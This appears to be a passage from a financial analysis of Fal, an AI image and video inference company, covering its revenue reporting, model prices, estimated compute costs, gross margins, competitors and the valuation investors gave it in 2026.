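It is also unclear how Fal counts revenue from the models it resells. Suppose a customer pays $1 for a video from a closed model, and Fal passes $0.80 to the model's developer. Fal could count the full $1 as revenue and the $0.80 as a cost (gross reporting), or count only the $0.20 it keeps as revenue (net reporting), and its profit would be $0.20 either way.

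US accounting rules base the choice between gross and net revenue reporting mainly on who controls the service before the customer receives it. Fal bills the customer and handles the request, which favours gross reporting. But when a partner hosts the model, the partner's machines make the video and the partner decides whether the model is available, which favours net reporting. A figure that one person gives a reporter may not follow these rules anyway.

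If half of the $800 million came from resale on these hypothetical terms, net reporting would reduce the total to $480 million. Fal has not disclosed its actual share of revenue from resale or which reporting method it uses.

### Who pays, and for what

Many of Fal's known customers build its models into their own products. Canva, which makes design software, can offer its users a picture generator without running the model itself. Quora does something similar with Poe, its app that gives people access to many AI models. On Fal's home page, Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, says Fal powers 40% of Poe's official image and video bots. The AI search company Perplexity is another customer.

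Advertisers may want hundreds of versions of one video, because programmatic advertising uses software to choose which ad to show each person. On the podcast Training Data, Fal's founders named this as a source of demand, along with personalised education, studios that work mainly with AI, and early interest from Hollywood.

Image editing brought in more money than video in late 2025, which surprised Fal's leaders. The company had expected video to lead its growth that year, according to TBPN Digest's *Fal raises $140M Series D led by Sequoia* (2025), a summary of an interview with Yurtseven. The first really good editing models then arrived around May. They let a shop show its boots against a new background, for example, without photographing them again.

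Video was harder to use commercially. A high-quality AI video advertisement still took more work than an ordinary shoot, partly because models couldn't keep a character looking the same across scenes. Fal expected video to follow the same path as image editing once the models improved, probably in 2026.

No later breakdown is public, so it is not known whether image editing still leads. Fal's choices suggest video has become more important. H3 Max and FLUX 3 Max are both video models, as were the first four models on its home page in September 2026. But these choices show where Fal expects growth and don't measure what its customers have spent.

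Sacra reports that 3 million developers use Fal to make more than 50 million creations a day. At annualised revenue of $400 million, Fal would earn about $1.1 million a day, or roughly two cents per creation. That is less than the price of a typical image, so most creations must be images or something equally cheap. Video could still bring in much of the revenue. If one creation in 40 were a video priced at $0.40, videos would account for nearly half of it.

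### Prices per image and per second

Fal usually charges per image for ready-made image models and per second of finished video for video models. The table gives list prices for four models. The H3 Max price took effect on 16 November 2026, and the prices for FLUX Kontext Pro and Veo 3 come from a copy of Fal's price list made in April.

| Model | Developer | List price | Typical purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
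| FLUX Kontext Pro | Black Forest Labs | $0.04 per image | One edited photograph: $0.04 |
| H3 Max, 768p | MiniMax and Fal | $0.08 per second | Five-second video: $0.40 |
| FLUX 3 Max, 720p | Black Forest Labs and Fal | $0.17 per second | Five-second video: $0.85 |
| Veo 3 | Google | $0.40 per second | Five-second video: $2.00 |

Fal also charges more for higher resolutions. H3 Max costs $0.05 per second at 480p and $0.16 at 1080p. A shop with 1,000 products would pay $400 for a five-second 768p video of each one if every first attempt were usable, or $1,200 if each product needed three attempts.

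Customers paid less than the list price for much of H3 Max's first few months. Fal's *MiniMax H3 Max Text to Video* lists a 50% launch discount that was due to end on "September 31", a date that doesn't exist. The discount fell to 35% in October and 30% in the first half of November, then ended. A customer who made the same number of 768p videos each month would have paid twice as much in December as in September.

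Fal discounted FLUX 3 Max even more heavily, with an introductory offer of 75% off, or about $0.04 a second at 720p. It later offered 50% off until 21 November, which made the price $0.085 a second.

Fal's *Flux 3 Text to Video* gives the same list price at 720p for FLUX 3 Max as for the ordinary FLUX 3, so customers pay nothing extra for the faster model. If it also uses less GPU time per video, Fal and Black Forest Labs can keep the savings.

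H3 Max is cheaper than many competing models but not the cheapest. Zhang gives its price as 0.58 yuan per second, against about 1 yuan for the standard version of Seedance 2.0 and 1.5 yuan for Seedance 2.5. ByteDance's Jimeng 3.0 costs 0.28 yuan. The prices for these three competing models are for 720p video, slightly lower in resolution than H3 Max's 768p.

### What one second of video costs Fal

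Fal hasn't disclosed how much GPU time H3 Max uses, but Nvidia's Sol-H3, a similar fast version of H3, took 1.653 seconds on eight chips to make a five-second clip. That gives a rough cost:

8 chips × 1.653 seconds / 5 seconds of video = 2.64 GPU-seconds per second of video

2.64 GPU-seconds × $5 per hour / 3,600 = $0.0037 per second of video

The $5 per GPU-hour is an assumption, and a cautious one, since small suppliers were renting out similar chips for about $3.65.

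Zhang's price of 0.58 yuan is about $0.09 at the November 2026 exchange rate, more than 20 times the estimated cost. Zhang probably converted Fal's list price of $0.08 at an older exchange rate. The chips account for less than 5% of the $0.08 price.

That would be an extraordinary profit, but the calculation leaves out most of what Fal has to pay for:

- Chips cost money when they are idle. If they work only half the time, the cost per video doubles.
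- Chips also cost money while they start up. Keeping eight of them occupied for 96 seconds, the time of Fal's faster WAN 2.1 start, would cost $1.07, as much as making 58 five-second clips.
- Fal has to pack each video into a file, store it and deliver it. Packing alone took 0.93 seconds in vLLM's tests of a similar system. If all eight chips waited during that time, the cost would rise to $0.0057 per second of video.
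- Fal charges the same price per second for longer clips, although each second of a fifteen-second clip takes about twice as much denoising time as each second of a five-second clip.
- MiniMax may receive a fee or a share of sales.
- Some customers pay less than the list price or nothing at all. Fal negotiates permanent discounts with large buyers, and Fal (2026) offers five free H3 Max videos a day without an account.
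- Fal also has to pay its staff and fund research, including the training that turned H3 into H3 Max.

### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, which include chips, delivery and model fees but usually not research or sales staff. Fal has not published its gross margin, and Sacra doesn't estimate it. Sacra argues that Fal's faster software lowers its computing costs, which lets it charge competitive prices and still make a profit. It also warns that margins could shrink if models become more alike and customers choose the cheapest host.

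A hypothetical example for H3 Max shows how much the result depends on discounts. It assumes that the chips sit idle while each file is packed, that they are in use half the time, and that MiniMax gets 20% of sales.

| Per second of 768p video | At the list price | At the 50% launch discount |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $0.0800 | $0.0400 |
| Chips | $0.0115 | $0.0115 |
| Fee to MiniMax | $0.0160 | $0.0080 |
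| Left for Fal | $0.0525 | $0.0205 |
| Gross margin | 66% | 51% |

Storage, delivery and cold starts would lower both margins. H3 Max may also use more or fewer chips per clip than Sol-H3 does.

Resold models are probably much less profitable. If Fal passes 80% of the price to the developer, its gross margin can't exceed 20%, however efficiently it runs the model. If half of its revenue came from such models and half from models like H3 Max at the list price, its overall margin would be about 43%. The mix of models could therefore affect Fal's profits more than a further cut in GPU time. This explains why Fal would want to improve models jointly with their developers instead of just reselling them.

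### Infinite Slop and the dispute over paid demand

Pieter Levels, known online as levelsio, launched Infinite Slop, the all-day H3 Max broadcast, on 30 August 2026. *500万人围观，AI终于造出了无限泔水机* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, gives Levels's first-day figures of 37,000 viewers and a peak of more than 1,000 watching at once.

Levels estimated that the site's computing cost about $4,000 a day, which Fal covered as a sponsor. That is close to the $3,456 a customer would have paid for 24 hours at the discounted launch price of $0.04 per second. The list price would have brought the total to $6,912. The sponsorship probably cost Fal less than Levels estimated. Even reserving eight chips for the site all day would cost $960 at $5 per GPU-hour.

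Zhang objects that a sponsored site can't show that anyone will pay for live AI video. Fal provided the computing power in return for publicity and a test of its system, which is a reasonable trade but not a sale. Zhang wanted to see customers pay for live video themselves, the cost per second fall as use grows, and margins on business contracts improve.

The site's own numbers support the objection. At $4,000 a day, each of the first day's viewers cost about 11 cents. If advertisers paid one cent per ad view, each viewer would have to see about 11 ads to cover the cost. The site has a link for buying ads, but it is unknown how many it has sold. In September it was also offering viewers $8,500 in cash prizes.

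In another experiment, which attracted more attention, Fal engineer Rehan Sheikh connected H3 Max to the streaming site Twitch on 29 August to broadcast an endless channel modelled on a joke in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. The post announcing it drew more than five million views in two days, according to 爱范儿. Twitch banned the channel, citing copyright among other reasons, and so did a second site, Kick. Sheikh moved to a third, Rumble, but a business that depended on live AI video would need a more reliable outlet.

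Zhang's objection, written about MiniMax after its shares had risen by more than 20% in two days, applies only to live video. Most of Fal's reported growth came from outside live video. Its annualised revenue had reached about $400 million by March 2026, five months before H3 Max came out. Canva, Quora and Perplexity added Fal's models to products people already used, so their demand doesn't depend on an endless video channel succeeding.

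Endorsements from business customers are also limited evidence of lasting demand, because they don't show how much the customers spend, and customers who pay by use can leave without cancelling a contract. Quora's figure means that 60% of Poe's official image and video bots ran without Fal, so Quora already had other ways to run such models. The share of customers who keep buying after a year would be better evidence, but that figure isn't public.

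## Competitors, and the case for and against the price

Investors valued Fal at about 20 times its reported annualised revenue. At that price, they are counting on years of further growth, which Fal will get only if customers keep buying from it when they could get similar videos elsewhere.

### Where else a customer could go

The boot shop has at least five alternatives to Fal. The first is to buy directly from the model's developer, since MiniMax, ByteDance and Google all sell their own video models. The shop would then depend on one fewer company, but it would lose the convenience of a single API.

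Fal's closest substitutes are other media hosts, such as Replicate and Runware, which also offer many image and video models through an API. If one of them hosts the model the shop uses, the shop's developer could switch by changing the API address, the key and the names of some settings.

General inference companies also run video models. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Baseten's chief executive, Tuhin Srivastava, compared the company's service to train tracks that can carry any model, including those that generate video or turn speech into text. The chief executive of Modal, a Baseten competitor, says Runway, which develops video models, is already a user (Bernhardsson, 2026, *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D*). These services suit companies with their own models and engineers, so using them would be extra work for the boot shop.

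A shop that already rents servers from a large cloud provider would find it convenient to generate videos there too, because the charges would go on the same bill. Google has its own video model, Veo. Amazon would earn something even if the shop chose Fal, because Fal rents GPUs from AWS.

Finally, the shop could run open-weight models on machines it rents or owns. This would keep its photographs off other companies' inference services, which have security failures. Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) reports that an intruder used internal credentials at Fireworks, another inference company, to access settings in a limited number of customers' jobs.

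Large customers can use more than one of these companies. DoorDash uses both Fireworks and Modal, and Shopify uses both Fireworks and Fal. So a well-known company on Fal's customer list may also give some of its business to competitors.

Customers may also leave as they grow. According to Sacra's *Fal.ai aims to own generative media stack*, teams often discover a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, build a prototype on Fal or Replicate, and then move their heavier workloads elsewhere.

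### The price of one H3 clip

MiniMax's H3 makes it possible to compare some of these options, because Fal sells one version of it and engineers have timed others on machines anyone can rent. The table uses the earlier assumption of $5 per GPU-hour and also assumes that rented chips are never idle.

| How the customer gets a five-second clip | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| H3 Max from Fal, at the list price | 2.78 seconds | $0.40 |
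| Original H3 on eight rented H200s | 39.67 seconds | $0.44 |
| FastH3 on eight rented B300s | About 4.5 seconds | $0.05 |
| Nvidia's Sol-H3 on eight rented B300s | About 2.6 seconds, with packing | $0.03 |

MiniMax's own service took 53.20 seconds in Fal's test. The $0.44 estimate is probably too high, because H200s usually rent for less than B300s. Even so, a customer who runs the original H3 saves little and waits much longer than with Fal. The fast versions are far cheaper than Fal if the customer can keep the chips busy.

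An eight-chip machine costs $40 an hour at this rate, and the same $40 would buy 100 clips from Fal. With FastH3, the machine could make about 800 clips an hour. Renting it is therefore cheaper than buying clips from Fal if it is busy more than an eighth of the time.

A small shop wouldn't save enough to justify running the model itself. Clips of 1,000 products would cost $400 from Fal, or about $50 on a rented machine. The $350 saved wouldn't cover an engineer's pay for setting up the model, and a shop in the United States would also need MiniMax's permission to use it.

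A design app that makes a million clips a month has more to gain from leaving Fal. It would pay Fal $400,000 a month at the list price, or $200,000 with a 50% discount. Renting three eight-chip machines all month would cost about $86,000, and they would be busy 58% of the time. The app would save at least $114,000 a month, enough to hire several engineers. Fal's biggest customers therefore have the strongest reason to leave, which fits the pattern Sacra describes.

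Fal can respond by offering larger discounts or renting the machines to these customers itself, probably at a lower margin either way. It can also sell models they can't download, such as FLUX 3 Max.

### What investors paid for similar companies

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annualised revenue. Investors use it for young companies with little or no profit.

| Company | Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple | Origin of the revenue figure |
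|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fal | October 2026 | $16 billion | $800 million | 20 | One unnamed person |
| Modal | October 2026 | $15.75 billion | Over $1 billion | Under 16 | Modal |
| Fireworks | July 2026 | $17.5 billion | Over $1 billion | Under 18 | Fireworks |
| Baseten | June 2026 | $13 billion | $600 million in March | About 22 | Sacra's estimate |
| Baseten | December 2026 | $30 billion | Perhaps $1.8 billion | About 17 | Estimate combined with Baseten's growth figure |
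| Higgsfield | August 2026 | $5.4 billion | $700 million | 7.7 | Higgsfield |

Modal's valuation rose especially fast. *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company was worth $4.65 billion five months before the venture firm Accel led its October round. For Fireworks, Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026) gives the amount raised as $1.51 billion. The revenue figure comes from *英伟达投资企业Fireworks估值达1750亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The article's headline gives the valuation as $175 billion, which is ten times too high.

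When Fal announced its round, Stanciuc wrote that Baseten was reportedly about to reach a $30 billion valuation. Baseten then announced on 3 December that it had raised $3 billion in two tranches, at valuations of $26 billion and $30 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation*). Its June round was also priced in steps, so *AI infrastructure startup Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives $13 billion only as the maximum.

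Baseten's December multiple is a rough estimate. Sacra's *Baseten* puts annualised revenue at $600 million in March, and Baseten says its recurring revenue has tripled since the June round. If revenue was still $600 million in June, it is now $1.8 billion. Revenue had probably grown by June, so both Baseten multiples in the table are likely too high.

Fal's multiple of 20 has the same problem, because it divides a valuation from October by annualised revenue of $800 million from "earlier this year". If annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by October, the multiple was 16, about the same as Modal's.

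Fireworks may soon be the most expensive of the group. Nexithon Technologies cites a Business Insider report from October that Fireworks was discussing a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, or up to 40 times its July revenue. But that revenue had grown fivefold in a year. At the same pace, it would have reached about $1.5 billion by October, for a multiple of 20 to 27.

### Why the multiples are hard to compare

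Most of these companies sell something different from Fal. Fireworks runs open models for other companies and helps tune them on private data (Dina, 2026, *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*). A customer with a tuned model may find it harder to leave than one that picks a video model from a catalogue. But Fireworks once earned more than half its revenue from a single customer, the coding company Cursor. Fal hasn't disclosed how much it earns from its largest customers.

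The Information describes Baseten as renting out Nvidia servers and helping developers train and run mainly open-source models. Modal sells inference, computing for training, and "sandboxes", which are isolated spaces where AI agents can run code. Demand for coding agents could therefore lift Modal's sales without helping Fal.

Higgsfield is the only other company in the table that specialises in images and video. Higgsfield (2026) reports more than 30 million users of its tools for creators, brands and agencies. It sells a finished product, while Fal sells the infrastructure that such products run on. At Higgsfield's multiple of 7.7, Fal would be worth about $6.2 billion. Investors may have paid a lower multiple for Higgsfield because creators can easily cancel or because it has to pay others for models and computing power, but it may also have been better value than Fal.

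Chip ownership also affects how the companies' valuations compare. ByteMaster (2026), in *Modal Labs привлекла $750 млн при оценке $15,75 млрд*, contrasts Modal, which owns no GPUs and rents from more than 20 cloud companies, with companies that borrow to buy chips. One of these, CoreWeave, paid $640 million in interest and lost $626 million in a single quarter. Its lenders have to be paid before its shareholders, so the value of its shares alone understates the price of the business. Fal also appears to rent most of its GPUs, but Baseten plans to buy its own data-centre capacity.

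The companies also describe their sales differently. Baseten reports recurring revenue, although Sacra says it charges by use. Bernhardsson gives an "annualized run rate" without defining it. Counting the full price of resold models as revenue may inflate Fal's figure more than those of companies that mostly run open models.

### Fal's multiple since 2025

Fal's valuation has risen mainly because its reported revenue has grown. The table pairs its valuations with the nearest available revenue figures, most of which are Sacra's estimates.

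| Round | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series B, February 2025 | $332 million | $25 million | 13 |
| Series C, July 2025 | $1.5 billion | $95 million | 16 |
| Series D, December 2025 | $4.5 billion | $285 million | 16 |
| Series E, April 2026 | $8 billion | $400 million | 20 |
| Series F, October 2026 | $16 billion | $800 million | 20 |

Between the first and last rows, the valuation rose 48-fold and revenue rose 32-fold, so the multiple rose by half. Between April and October, the valuation and reported revenue both doubled, so the multiple didn't change.

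If the $800 million figure includes large sums that Fal passes on to model developers, the real multiple is higher. In the earlier example, in which Fal kept only $480 million, it would be 33.

An unchanged multiple may still be too high, because growth normally slows as a company gets larger, and slower growth justifies a lower multiple. Fal's growth already appears to have slowed since February.

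### Working backwards from $16 billion

Another way to judge the price is to ask how much Fal would have to sell for its investors to make a reasonable profit. Suppose they want 15% a year for five years. The company would then have to be worth:

$16 billion × 1.15⁵ = $32.2 billion

By 2031 Fal will probably be growing more slowly, and buyers will pay less for each dollar of revenue. At a final multiple of six, it would need:

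$32.2 billion / 6 = $5.4 billion of annual revenue

Starting from $800 million, that takes growth of 46% a year.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed multiple of six. A reasonable multiple depends on gross margin, because staff, research and profit all have to come out of the revenue left after direct costs. If buyers pay ten times gross profit, for example, a company is worth six times its revenue at a 60% margin but twice its revenue at a 20% margin.

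| Gross margin in 2031 | Final revenue multiple | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | $4.0 billion | 38% |
| 60% | 6 | $5.4 billion | 46% |
| 40% | 4 | $8.0 billion | 59% |
| 20% | 2 | $16.1 billion | 82% |

If Fal mostly resold closed models at a 20% gross margin, it would need three times as much revenue to justify the same price as it would at a 60% margin. The multiple of ten times gross profit is also an assumption, but it gives plausible results. For a company with a 60% gross margin, it equals six times revenue, or 24 times profit if the company keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit. A company with a 20% gross margin can't keep that much, because it has only a fifth of its revenue left before operating expenses.

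Three other changes would affect the 46%:

- **Dilution:** Fal will issue more shares to employees and perhaps to new investors. If the number of shares grows by 5% a year and brings in no money, revenue must grow by 54% a year.
- **The investors' target:** 15% is modest for shares that are risky and hard to sell. A target of 25% raises the growth needed to 59% a year.
- **The starting point:** If Fal's annualised revenue was already $1 billion in October, 40% a year is enough. If its revenue after payments to developers was only $480 million, it needs 62%.

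All of these rates are far below Fal's recent growth of about 12% a month, which compounds to almost 290% a year. But growth has to last. If revenue grew by 150% in 2027 and the growth rate then halved every year, Fal would reach $6.3 billion by 2031, more than enough. If growth instead began at 100% and halved every year, revenue would reach only $3.6 billion, and investors would earn about 6% a year. Much of the investors' return could therefore depend on growth in 2027.

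### The investors' case

Fal's investors begin their case with the size of the market. Bessemer partner Goldberg and two colleagues wrote in February 2025 that video made up about 65% of internet traffic and that AI-made video would become an enormous market. Sequoia's *Partnering with fal*, which announced the firm's Series D investment, puts that share at more than 80% and predicts that generative media will become bigger than today's visual media.

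Internet traffic is a poor guide to Fal's sales, whichever figure is right, because traffic grows with every viewing, while Fal charges for each video it makes. If a million people watch the same advertisement, Fal is paid once. The market would be much larger if advertisers made a separate video for each viewer, but that would require generation to become very cheap.

Fal's actual growth is better evidence. Its annualised revenue rose about eightfold in roughly a year, from Sacra's estimate for July 2025 to the later $800 million figure. But Modal grew more than 15-fold in a year, and Baseten about 20-fold. Rapid growth is therefore common among inference companies and doesn't by itself explain why Fal should have a higher multiple than Modal.

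The second argument concerns scale. Gur told Bloomberg, "The more scale you have, the more likely you are to win." A large buyer can reserve more chips during a shortage, negotiate a better price and keep its machines busier without making customers wait longer.

The $1.3 billion helps Fal most against smaller media hosts, because its bigger competitors are also well funded. Baseten's latest round was more than twice the size of Fal's, Fireworks' July round was slightly larger than Fal's, and Amazon and Google are vastly larger than all three startups.

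Bessemer's Goldberg also credits Fal's software with a tenfold cut in cost and waiting time, and Sequoia calls Fal's kernel and compiler team one of the best in the world. Both firms made these claims while announcing their own investments in Fal, and Goldberg discloses in her post that she has known Yurtseven since college. Fal's later work on H3 Max and FLUX 3 Max supports their praise to some extent.

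The last part of the case for the price is Fal's catalogue. Sequoia emphasises that Fal offers both open and closed models, including OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, and often adds new ones on the day they come out. Sacra's *Fal.ai distribution layer for generative media* explains that large customers want many models because one job often needs several. The boot shop, for example, might generate a picture, edit its background, turn it into a video and then increase the resolution. With Fal, it can do all four steps through one account and get one bill.

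Fal's catalogue grew from "hundreds" of models in early 2025 to more than 1,000 in September 2026, so developers are clearly willing to supply models to it. But a convenient catalogue doesn't lock customers in, as Quora's partial use of Fal shows, and other hosts can sign agreements with the same developers.

### The sceptics' case

Nvidia's release of Sol-H3 is the best evidence that Fal's lead in speed won't last. A competitor with the right chips and MiniMax's permission can use the code to match much of Fal's work without a team like Fal's.

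Fal's engineers can also use published methods, so such releases lower Fal's costs too. But if every host's costs fall together, competition will probably pass most of the savings to customers. Fal's better defence is to keep making improvements, as it did with H3 Max Turbo and FLUX 3 Max. This requires constant research spending, which reduces profit even when gross margin is high.

Another objection is that model developers can sell directly to Fal's customers. A company as large as Adobe could negotiate with Google for Veo itself. The developer of a popular closed model could also demand a larger share of what Fal charges for using it.

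So far, ByteDance, MiniMax and Black Forest Labs have all worked with Fal. Their deals suggest that these developers value Fal's customers and engineers, but the deals can end, and nobody outside the companies knows how long they last.

Sacra warns of price competition, which would make the required growth harder to reach. According to Zhang's figures, ByteDance's Jimeng 3.0 already costs about half as much as H3 Max.

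If Fal's average price fell by 30% a year, it would have to make 109% more videos each year to increase revenue by 46% a year (1.46 / 0.70 = 2.09). After five years it would be making about 40 times as many as now. Cheaper video would attract new uses, such as personal advertisements, which could make this growth possible. But Fal's cost per video would also need to fall by about 30% a year to keep the same gross margin.

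The broadest objection is that investors are overpaying for all inference companies. Nexithon Technologies comes close to this view in an article on Fireworks, arguing that Fireworks' proposed price assumes growth nobody has disclosed. Fal's price also depends on growth that outsiders can't check.

Growth elsewhere in the industry gives some support to the prices. Modal's valuation rose 3.4-fold in five months, while its usage tripled. Baseten's valuation rose 2.3-fold after June, while its recurring revenue tripled, so its valuation fell relative to revenue. In a bubble driven only by enthusiasm, prices would have risen much faster than sales.

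But sales can depend on the same enthusiasm, because many customers of inference companies are start-ups spending investors' money. One of Modal's customers, the coding company Cognition, raised more than $3 billion on the day Baseten announced its round. On a smaller scale, Fal planned a fund for generative media start-ups after its Series D, and Sacra describes the fund as a way to create future customers. Established buyers such as Adobe, Canva and Shopify rely less on investors' money, but the share of Fal's revenue that comes from them isn't public.

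The similar multiples are also weaker evidence than they look, because some of the same investors helped set them. Nvidia, which also sells the chips, invested in Fal, Fireworks and Baseten, and Sound Ventures invested in both Fal and Baseten. If these investors are too optimistic about inference, comparing these companies with each other won't reveal the mistake.

A fall in start-up funding could reduce both what Fal's customers spend and what investors will pay for each dollar of its revenue. If annualised revenue dropped by a quarter to $600 million and its valuation fell from 20 times revenue to ten, Fal would be worth $6 billion, 62.5% less than in October.
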